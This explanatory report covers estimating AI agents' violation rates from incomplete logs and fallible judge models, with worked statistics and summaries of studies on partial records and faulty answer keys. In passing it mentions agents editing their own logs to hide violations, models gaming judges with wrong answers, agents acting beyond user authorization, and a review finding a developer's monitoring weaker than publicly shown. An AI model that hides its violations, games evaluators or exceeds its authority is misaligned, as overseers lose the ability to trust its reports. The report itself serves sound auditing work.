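The values in the second column are accurate only if the estimate of d in the first column is accurate. An auditor shouldn't assume that d equals the log's overall coverage, because a log can record 90% of all actions and still miss most violations. Retries and errors are often poorly recorded, and an agent that can edit its log may remove the entries that show its violations. An auditor can estimate d by planting harmless violations and counting how many reach the log.

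A second log helps if its gaps are unrelated to those in the first. If each of two logs has an independent 50% chance of recording a violation, the chance that at least one records it is 75%. If neither log showed a violation, the probability that one occurred would fall from 10% to about 2.7%. If both logs depend on the same faulty software, the second may add no information.

A missing log entry makes it more likely that the agent skipped a step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent skipped a required approval, and the log records 90% of the approvals given. Of 1,000 refunds that need approval, 100 would have no approval entry because the agent never asked, and another 90 because the log lost it. A missing entry therefore raises the probability of a violation from 10% to about 53%. If the log lost half of all approvals, the probability would rise only to about 18%.

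A missing approval record is a good reason to investigate whether the agent broke the rule. But even with a fairly reliable log, reporting every missing approval as a violation would be wrong in nearly half of cases.

### Legal presumptions about missing evidence

A court generally has to decide a case even when the evidence is incomplete, so the law assigns the burden of proof to one side and sometimes shifts it. For example, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the rules on liability for defective products, normally requires a person seeking compensation to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. According to a summary by the European Parliament, that person can also ask a court for access to relevant evidence the manufacturer holds.

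Under Article 10(2) of the revised Product Liability Directive, as quoted by the law firm CMS, the court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. Bird & Bird's *Has the revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof* calls this a sort of reversal, although the basic rule still places the burden on the claimant. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A court can also protect trade secrets, for example by allowing redacted documents, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to withhold a log.

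Suppose a robot lawnmower injures someone and its manufacturer refuses to hand over the log. The log may show that the mower ignored its sensors, or it may show nothing wrong but reveal something else the manufacturer wants to keep private. The court can presume a defect in either case. This gives the manufacturer a reason to disclose the log and spares the injured person from having to prove a defect with evidence they can't obtain. But an engineer learns very little from the presumption about what the mower did.

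The Directive's incentive may also have a gap. The right of access covers evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so it may not include a log that the manufacturer never made. Rules requiring companies to keep logs would help close this gap.

The shop could adopt its own presumption that any refund above $100 without an approval record was unapproved. That would encourage staff to keep the records, and it might be a sensible reason to withdraw the agent's permission to make payments. The accountant would still need to list these refunds separately from those that a complete approval log proves were violations. Otherwise, if a month of approval records were lost, the agent would appear to have made every refund above $100 that month without approval.

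## How can a failure rate be estimated from missing logs and an imperfect judge?

The shop may also want to know how often its agent breaks the refund policy. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 requests last month. The shop has logs for 900 of them, and a judge model flags 90 of those as violations. The true violation rate may differ from 10% because the judge makes mistakes and nobody knows what happened in the other 100 runs.

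### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose people have labelled a separate set of runs and found that the judge catches 80% of the faulty ones (its recall) and clears 95% of the sound ones (its specificity). If f is the share of the 900 runs that are faulty, the judge's flags are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

share flagged = recall × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)

0.10 = 0.80f + 0.05(1 − f)

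Solving for f gives

f = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

f = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.067

The estimate is therefore 6.7%, or 60 runs. As a check, the judge would flag 48 of the 60 faulty runs and 42 of the 840 sound ones, for a total of 90. The calculation gives the number of faulty runs but doesn't identify them.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and shows that the uncorrected share can be too high or too low. The share flagged by the shop's judge is too high when fewer than 20% of runs are faulty and too low when more than 20% are. If the agent's failure rate fell from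 40% to 5%, the flagged share would fall only from 35% to about 9%.

### Why the logs are missing

The correction covers only the 900 runs with logs. Whether 6.7% is also a fair estimate for the other 100 depends on why their logs are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore why data are missing, and statisticians now use three categories based on that work.

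| Category | Example | Estimate for all 1,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random: every run is equally likely to lose its log | The logging software drops one run in ten by chance | 6.7% |
| Missing at random: the loss depends only on facts the auditor has for every run | Long runs lose their logs more often, but among runs of the same length, faulty and sound ones are equally likely to | 7.5%, in the calculation below |
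| Missing not at random: the loss depends on the fault itself, even among otherwise similar runs | The agent's mistake crashes the machine that holds the log | Anything from 6.0% to 16.0% |

The name "missing at random" is confusing because the losses can follow a strong pattern. Suppose billing records show that 800 of the runs were short and 200 were long. The shop has logs for 780 short runs, of which 5% were faulty, and for 120 long runs, of which 17.5% were faulty. That makes 39 + 21 = 60 faulty runs, as before. Long runs are 20% of all runs but only 13% of the logs, so the auditor should weight each group's failure rate by its share of all runs, which gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 17.5% = 7.5%.

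Agent logs often go missing for reasons related to the agent's behaviour. If the agent's own mistakes cause some runs to crash, discarding incomplete runs can make the failure rate look too low. An agent that gets stuck is also more likely to be cut off by a step limit, timeout or cost cap, and its log can't show what it would have done next. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that when timeouts interrupt runs, small differences in efficiency can produce large differences in measured accuracy.

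An auditor can create the same problem by choosing which transcripts to read. If the accountant searches for "sorry" and reads only the matches, the failure rate among them applies only to runs where the agent apologized. An agent that broke the policy without noticing probably wouldn't have apologized.

### The lowest and highest possible rates

An auditor who doesn't know why the logs are missing can still put limits on the rate. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived these limits by giving every missing case the lowest possible value and then the highest. For the shop, taking the 60 faulty runs as correct for now:

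- If none of the missing runs was faulty, the rate is 60 / 1,000 = 6.0%.
- If all of them were faulty, the rate is (60 + 100) / 1,000 = 16.0%.

The range between the limits is always as wide as the share of missing runs, here ten percentage points. It would be just as wide for 100,000 runs with the same share of missing logs.

Manski applied the method to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later. Of those 64, 21 had a home. Between 20% and 59% of the original 106 therefore had a home. The share among the men they found was 33%, but this may not hold for the whole group, because a man who has moved into a home may be easier or harder to find than one who hasn't.

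Comparing two failure rates is even harder, because the uncertainties in both estimates add up. Suppose the shop updates its agent and the next month's range is 3.0% to 13.0%. The failure rate could have fallen by as much as 13 percentage points or risen by as much as 7.

The auditor can narrow the range by assuming how the failure rate of the missing runs compares with that of the logged ones. If the missing runs failed three times as often, 20 of the 100 were faulty and the overall rate is 80 / 1,000 = 8.0%. If they failed between one and three times as often, the overall rate is between 6.7% and 8.0%. The auditor can't test this assumption with the 900 logs, but might be able to with other evidence, such as customer complaints about the missing runs or a random sample of the lost logs recovered from a backup.

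*Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) shows how a single published figure can hide such an assumption. In a US survey of young adults, 18.4% of the sample gave no employment status for 1991, so the employment rate could have been anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Applying the survey's standard weights gave 79.6%, which is correct only if 86.7% of nonrespondents had jobs, compared with 78.0% of respondents. Other research on the same survey had found lower employment among people who dropped out. An auditor can do the same calculation on a company's reported failure rate to find out what the company has assumed about its missing runs.

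### Adding sampling error

The limits of 6.0% and 16.0% treat the 60 faulty runs as an exact count. But the judge's recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. If the shop wants to know the agent's long-run failure rate, the 900 logged runs are also only a sample of its work. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which combines these sources of error:

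variance = [s(1 − s)/n + f²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − f)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (r + c − 1)²

Here, s is the share of n runs that the judge flagged, r is its recall measured on m₁ faulty runs, and c is its specificity measured on m₀ sound runs. If people labelled 100 runs of each kind, the standard error is about 3.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the logged runs is 0.7% to 12.6%. With the worst cases for the missing logs included, the range for all runs is 0.6% to 21.4%.

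About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity. Most runs are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate considerably changes the number of flags. If the true specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected failure rate would be zero. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the labels unevenly. Their rule would assign about 164 of the 200 labels to sound runs and 36 to faulty ones, reducing the margin of error from 6.0 points to 5.0.

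In Horowitz and Manski's employment survey, the sampling error was only about one point at each end of an 18-point range, so missing answers were by far the larger problem. For the shop, missing logs and the judge's errors are both large problems. More labels would help with the judge's errors, but missing logs would still add ten points to the range.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 900 runs were repeated attempts at 50 tasks, one badly written task could cause many faults, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in comparing reviews of 82 scientific papers by recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times to get confidence intervals, each time drawing whole papers at random and varying the judge's error rates. An auditor could draw whole tasks in the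 same way.

### What it means to find nothing

If a person reads 300 randomly chosen logs and finds no faults, the failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of finding no faults in n logs is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is roughly 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after 300 clean logs is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

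The rule requires a random sample. Three hundred clean logs from short, successful runs would be weak evidence about long or failed ones. Even a random sample of the shop's logs covers only runs that have logs. If up to 1% of those runs were faulty, and every run without a log was too, the overall rate could be as high as 10.9%.

The shop's judge couldn't replace the human reader here. With a specificity of 95%, it should raise about 15 false alarms on 300 sound runs. If it raised none, the most likely explanation would be that its specificity had changed since people measured it.

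Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality gate of an agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate had flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Because the gate caught none of the 23, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 13% on its recall. This limit applies to future defects only if they resemble the 23 that the reviewers found.

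### Using a random set of human labels

With the same 200 labels, the auditor can often do better by choosing the runs at random from the 900 under audit. A method called prediction-powered inference then uses the labels to measure how far the judge overstates the failure rate, and subtracts that amount from the judge's figure for the remaining runs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

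estimate = share flagged among unlabelled runs − average of (judge's label − human label) among labelled runs

where each label is 1 for a faulty run and 0 for a sound one.

Suppose people find 15 faulty runs among the 200. The judge flags 12 of those and ten runs that aren't faulty. Its total of 22 is seven too high, which overstates the failure rate by 3.5 percentage points. The judge flags 68 of the other 700 runs, or 9.7%. Subtracting the 3.5 points gives an estimated failure rate of 6.2%.

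The human labels alone would have given 15 / 200 = 7.5%. The new estimate is lower because the judge flagged 11% of the labelled runs but only 9.7% of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to have a slightly higher fault rate. A tuned version of the method, PPI++, adjusts the estimate less when the judge is unreliable. Here it would make about 40% of the adjustment and give 7.0%.

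Chen and colleagues' formulas let an auditor compare the expected margins of error for the shop's judge, given 200 random labels and a true failure rate of 6.7%.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ±3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.0 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±2.9 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. But in this example, only the tuned version of prediction-powered inference improves on ignoring the judge. Faults are rare here, and the judge's false alarms are nearly as common as the faults.

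Lee and colleagues found a similar limit on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For all seven judge models they tested, the Rogan-Gladen correction would have been less precise than using the same number of human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's judgments was more precise than using human labels alone. An auditor who can collect only a few hundred labels should therefore consider estimating the rate from a random sample that people label, and using the judge mainly to find individual violations.

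Prediction-powered inference can give a badly wrong estimate if the labelled runs aren't a random sample. Suppose the auditor uses the earlier set of 100 faulty and 100 sound runs, on which the judge misses 20 faults and raises five false alarms. The judge understates the failure rate in that set by 7.5 points, so the method would add 7.5 points to the 10% flagged and return 17.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 6.7%, because it uses separate error rates for faulty and sound runs. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations where the share of faulty runs changed but the judge's error rates stayed the same.

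### When the correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen correction depends on the judge making mistakes at the same rates in the audited runs as in the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the judge's error rates differed between two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

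Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's recall and specificity with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when they are poor, instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favourable answer. The shop would need new labels after changing the model behind its agent, even if it kept the same judge.

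The corrected failure rate can come out negative, which is impossible for a real rate. For example, it would be −1.3% if the shop's judge had flagged only 4% of runs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, reports negative rates in three of four cases on one dataset, where the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels. Some researchers replace negative results with zero. An auditor who does this should also report the original figure, because it may show that the error rates are wrong.

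The judge's recall can also vary with the type of fault. In the ordering agent's conversations, the judge was better at detecting a reply in the wrong language than an error that spanned several messages, such as losing track of the customer's basket. Recall measured mostly on simple faults would therefore be too high for an agent whose faults are mostly complicated. The gate was a more extreme case because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's quality scores. If a check misses every fault and never raises a false alarm, its recall plus its specificity minus one is zero, and the correction requires dividing by that number.

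Gaps in the logs can cause a similar error. Suppose the judge's 80% recall was measured on complete transcripts, but many of the 900 logs lack tool results, and the judge catches only 60% of the faults across all 900. The corrected rate should then be 0.05 / 0.55 = 9.1%, not 6.7%. Edwards and colleagues recommend letting the error rates differ between groups when mistakes depend on a known characteristic. The shop would therefore label some complete and some incomplete logs and correct each group separately. The people labelling the incomplete logs would need another source, such as the payment system's records.

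## How much do verdicts change when the assessor sees only part of the record?

The last calculation assumed that missing tool results cut the judge's recall from 80% to 60%. Researchers measure such effects by giving a judge the same run twice, once with part of the record hidden. The agent's behaviour is identical both times, so any consistent change in the verdict comes from what the judge could see.

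In the experiments, judges are clearly less accurate when the hidden part of the record contains the fault. They are also confident in verdicts that the record can't support, though some models much more than others. Judges with partial records tend to blame steps that come too late in the run, but they don't consistently become harsher or more lenient about whether anything went wrong.

### Judging a refund by the reply

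*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk much like the shop's. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates to a person, and replies. The script makes no mistakes, so Mohammadi could plant one fault in a run and know exactly what was wrong with it. The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Four of the six faults leave the reply to the customer word-for-word the same.

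The main judge was Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model. One version received only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The other received every step and was told to check each one.

| Planted fault | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged from all steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 100% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 34% | 100% |
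| Paid without checking eligibility | 74% | 100% |
| Paid an unauthorized amount | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing (changes the reply) | 100% | 96% |
| Added an invented promise (changes the reply) | 50% | 18% |
| All faults | 61% | 86% |
| No fault (false alarms) | 33% | 0% |

The judge that saw only the agent's reply couldn't detect unchecked payments, because the reply is the same whether or not the agent checked. It still flagged about three-quarters of them. Mohammadi compared faulty runs with the correct runs they came from. For the four faults that don't change the reply, the judge gave the same verdict on both runs in all 151 pairs.

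The apparent success came from false alarms. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full refunds, 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, and 10 of 16 correct refusals to refund an order twice, but none of the other 50 correct runs. Unchecked and unauthorized payments could occur only where a refund was due, and the judge often flagged those cases even when the run was correct. If 5% of a shop's runs had faults like these, only about 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct.

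Mohammadi had tried to prevent these false alarms by telling the judge that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of a failure, and that it should report a fault only if the reply itself gave a reason. The false alarms may have occurred anyway because the prompt left other grounds for suspicion. For example, it also listed claims that no observation supports as a type of fault, and a judge that sees no observations can't tell whether "I have refunded your order" is such a claim.

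The false-alarm rate wasn't stable either. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, false alarms on the 100 correct runs fell from 33 to 23. Recall on the four invisible faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although the judge had the same evidence.

The two versions of the judge differed in both instructions and evidence, so Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. The results below are for the four faults that don't change the reply. Each result is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged, in percentage points.

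| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw only the reply | 0 | 0 |
| Saw all steps | 69 | 100 |

The judge therefore needed the steps to detect these faults, and the right instruction helped it use them.

Seeing the full record didn't help the judge catch invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which no earlier step mentioned. The full-record judge checked all six steps, found nothing wrong and declared the run correct with 92% confidence. The reply-only judge flagged more of these promises, but it also flagged many of the correct originals. After subtracting false alarms, the two judges did about equally well, at 16 and 18 points.

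### Finding the step that went wrong

An auditor who knows that a run failed may still need to find out where it went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs by three agent systems on research and programming tasks. For each run, experts marked the component responsible for the failure and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and didn't, the decisive step is the missed check.

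An earlier benchmark, Who&When, records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its 184 cases, developers can't reliably locate the fault from those logs. For example, an agent that writes a wrong figure may have miscalculated or copied the figure from a message that the log omits.

Chen and colleagues hid parts of their own records from a judge model to measure the effect on its verdicts. The metadata in the table includes the task instructions, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

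| What the judge saw | Correct component | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative gain in finding the step, from 17% to 30%. Even with the full record, the judge chose the wrong step in about 70% of cases. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the experts' own first labels for the step agreed only moderately (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

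*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) plants faults whose effects appear several steps later. In each run, a system must update a ticket, document or order. One component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, later components follow it correctly, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. In the shop, the agent might pick the wrong order from a customer's history, and the payment tool would then refund that order without raising an error.

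Zhu and Pu had five models judge 216 faulty runs and 96 correct ones. With the full record, all five detected nearly every fault. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also named the step where the fault began in 97% of cases, while Qwen 3.7 Max did so in 34%. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs. The models still detected nearly every fault, which was easy because the result of the final check remained visible, but none named the step where the fault began in more than 0.5% of cases.

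About 99% of the models' answers mistakenly named the later step that changed the wrong record. An auditor with such a log could blame the payment tool for a mistake the agent made when choosing the order. Hiding only the reference that each component had chosen, with everything else visible, reduced every model's accuracy at identifying the error's origin to zero.

TraceElephant gives some evidence of the same difficulty in real failures. Even with full records of Magentic-One's runs, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Magentic-One's early planning mistakes often had no visible effect until later. The other two systems in the paper didn't show this pattern.

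### Does the agent's written reasoning help?

Mohammadi cites research by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought can far outperform monitors that see only its actions and outputs. That seems plausible for misconduct, because a model may write down an intention that its actions don't reveal.

For locating mistakes, Chen and colleagues consider it more important to record the inputs each component had when it acted than to record its reasoning. Who&When already includes some intermediate reasoning, but without the inputs, a judge can't tell whether a mistake came from a component's reasoning or from bad information it was given. The field that mattered most to Zhu and Pu was also a record of something other than intermediate reasoning, namely the choice itself.

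These studies address different questions, so they don't establish how much accuracy a judge would lose if a log lacked only the reasoning. The loss probably depends on the audited model, since some agents write little reasoning and some write false justifications.

### When seeing less helps

More evidence can also make a judge worse. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by agents that used websites. Experts labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that might have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini judged the runs using a screenshot of the final web page, its accessibility tree (a text outline of the page), both, or neither.

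| Final page | Successful runs recognized | Loops recognized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither version | 74% | 59% |
| Screenshot | 78% | 19% |
| Accessibility tree | 86% | 46% |
| Both | 82% | 17% |

Without the page, the judge rejected more runs that had succeeded. When it called a run successful, it was right 61% to 65% of the time in all four conditions, so here the missing evidence mainly made the judge too harsh. But adding both versions of the page made it miss most of the loops. Loops are visible in the list of actions, and the page may have distracted the judge from that list. The judge also reported fewer loops, and the share of its reports that were correct rose from 78% to 93%.

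GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, but Zhu and Pu found a similar effect in newer ones. When they hid the tool inputs and state changes, four of the five models located the origin of the fault at least as well as before. Qwen 3.7 Max improved from 40% to at least 81% on the runs used for this test. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later events can distract a model from the origin. An auditor should therefore keep the full record but test which parts help the judge answer a particular question.

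### Do assessors notice that something is missing?

Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of runs in which the fault began in different places but the visible records were identical. The correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the prompt explicitly allowed that answer. A mark replaced each hidden field, so the models could see that the record was incomplete.

No model gave a single origin as its answer when very little of the record was visible. The models often did so when they saw more of the record, but still too little to distinguish the two runs. The table shows how often they gave this unsupported answer with the basic prompt and with one that told them to rule out other possible origins before answering.

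| Model | Basic prompt | Told to rule out alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

This is the clearest evidence of unwarranted confidence, and it suggests that a detailed but inadequate log can be more misleading than a nearly empty one. The stricter prompt also raised the share of answerable cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly answered "insufficient evidence" from 24% to 34%.

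An omission that leaves no mark is probably harder to notice. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 couldn't reliably tell records with a missing reply from faithful ones.

A judge's stated confidence may also be unreliable when it sees only part of the record. In Mohammadi's experiment, the confidence of the judge that saw only the reply differed from its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the judge that saw every step. These figures depend on the test set, in which three-quarters of the cases were faulty.

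### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults are reliably labeled, but they may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own. Mohammadi also had Qwen 2.5 14B run the support desk for 60 requests. A rule-checking program found faults in 13 of these runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early.

The judge that saw every step flagged only six of the 13, though it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the request. The planted early stops were easier to notice because they always ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the matter.

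The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the program had passed, while the other judge flagged four of those 47. The sample is small, the same model served as agent and judge, and the program can't detect two of the six kinds of fault, so these results don't establish that the reply alone is better evidence. But they show that perfect recall on planted faults may not carry over to real ones.

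Zhu and Pu found a similar gap between planted and real faults. Their best models found the origin of 97% of planted faults, but none of the five models found the decisive step in more than 24% of 218 real failures from TraceElephant. Part of the gap may come from uncertainty in the experts' labels and from the shortening of each long input to 3,000 characters. When Zhu and Pu hid the records' contents, accuracy fell to zero on the real failures and nearly to zero on the planted faults. The harm from missing contents therefore doesn't seem limited to planted faults, although planted faults can exaggerate how well a judge does with a full record.

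### When a company chooses what to withhold

The researchers decided what to hide in these experiments, but in practice the organization under review often decides, and its reasons may be related to what the evidence shows.

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked from the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

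The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. The extra evidence changed their view of the monitoring but didn't reverse their overall verdict. No comparable group of reviewers assessed the public version alone, so this is a single case and not an experiment. The reviewers also worked only from a report, without the underlying logs.

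The omission made the public picture too favourable, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic intended that effect. A company might withhold examples of failed monitoring because they would help someone evade it, even though leaving them out gives readers a biased picture.

METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

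This time, METR's readers were the ones who saw only part of the record. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR acknowledging that the published version lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

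A reviewer can at least disclose whether redacted material mattered to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't verify this, but they learn which conclusions depend on evidence they haven't seen.

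## What happens to a verdict when the assessor has the wrong task description?

An assessor with the wrong rules can reach the wrong verdict even with a complete log. The accountant with last year's policy had every entry for the headphones refund and would still have reported a breach. The assessor's copy of the rules may also contain a wrong answer, omit a permission or a limit, or be so vague that two careful readers reach opposite verdicts.

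### Four wrong verdicts

A capable system can look incompetent if the assessor's list of acceptable answers is too short. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 answers that a dataset's labels counted as wrong but human annotators judged factually correct. Judge models given only the dataset's reference answers scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. In a set of 624 answers, judging by the references alone wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66. A match with the reference was therefore strong evidence that an answer was right, much stronger than a mismatch was that it was wrong.

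The opposite error is to credit a system with a skill because it passed a test it had learned to game. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies models that win a judge's approval with wrong answers. In one problem, the correct population of a city was 12,000. A small model miscalculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, overlooked the word "twice" in the question, and answered 1,550. The judge accepted the answer, which was short and in the expected format. An assessor who defined success as the judge's approval would conclude that the model had solved the problem.

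Permitted conduct can look like a violation when the assessor never sees the permission. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests whether agents do more than the user authorized. In one run, the agent explained how to publish a software package and went ahead only after the simulated user gave permission. The correct verdict was that there was nothing to judge. Without the user's message, the agent would appear to have answered a question about publishing and then started publishing on its own initiative.

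A real violation can also pass because the assessor doesn't know about a limit. *FAVA* (2026) describes a program that extracts an agent's permissions and limits from its instructions and uses formal logic to decide whether an action is allowed. In one test, the extraction step missed a code repository's own rules on tests and exports, so the logic check had no rule against the action and allowed it. FAVA checks actions before they happen, but an assessor who reviewed the action later without those rules would make the same mistake. The judge in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reviews finished runs, but it looks only for the forbidden actions on a list supplied with each task, so it will pass any violation missing from that list.

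Limits missing from the task description are probably harder to discover than missing permissions. A company whose agent is wrongly accused has good reason to look for the missing permission, but few people will contest a verdict that clears the agent.

### Judges with a wrong answer key

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. Each model marked the same answers without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately false one, which might have a flipped sign or be ten times too large. The table shows the average error, measured against marks that three people had agreed on, as a share of the available marks.

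| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Average of the five models' marks | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% |

Every model graded better with no answer key than with a false one. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the false key lowered the marks by roughly 29% to 60%, depending on the model. Averaging the five models' marks didn't fix this, because all five had the same false key.

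The models still mostly ranked better answers above worse ones. The rank correlation between the averaged marks and the human marks was 0.77 with false solutions and 0.85 with none. A faulty key may therefore distort a comparison between two agents less than it distorts either agent's pass rate, provided the faults don't favour one agent.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on long answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions. It measures the judges' agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across five judges was 0.69 with an expert's reference answer, 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference that an editor had made wrong while keeping its style.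 A nearly correct answer key misleads judges, though they can apparently disregard one that is obviously irrelevant.

A judge's verdicts can also get worse when it writes its own reference answer. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct response from pairs on questions it couldn't answer, kappa was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with an expert's. An auditor who asks the judge to write a missing reference should have a person check it before the judge uses it.

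### Do stronger judges or better instructions help?

Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges notice that a reference was wrong and overrule it. Most of the evidence suggests that stronger judges do this less often than weaker ones.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges with false reference answers in place of the correct ones. The reference for a question about a goalkeeper might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann (a plausible swap) or to someone who never played football (a random swap). They counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference supplied, even a false one, because a reference may be more up to date than the judge's own knowledge. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges departed furthest from the false references.

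| Judge | Original reference | Random swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
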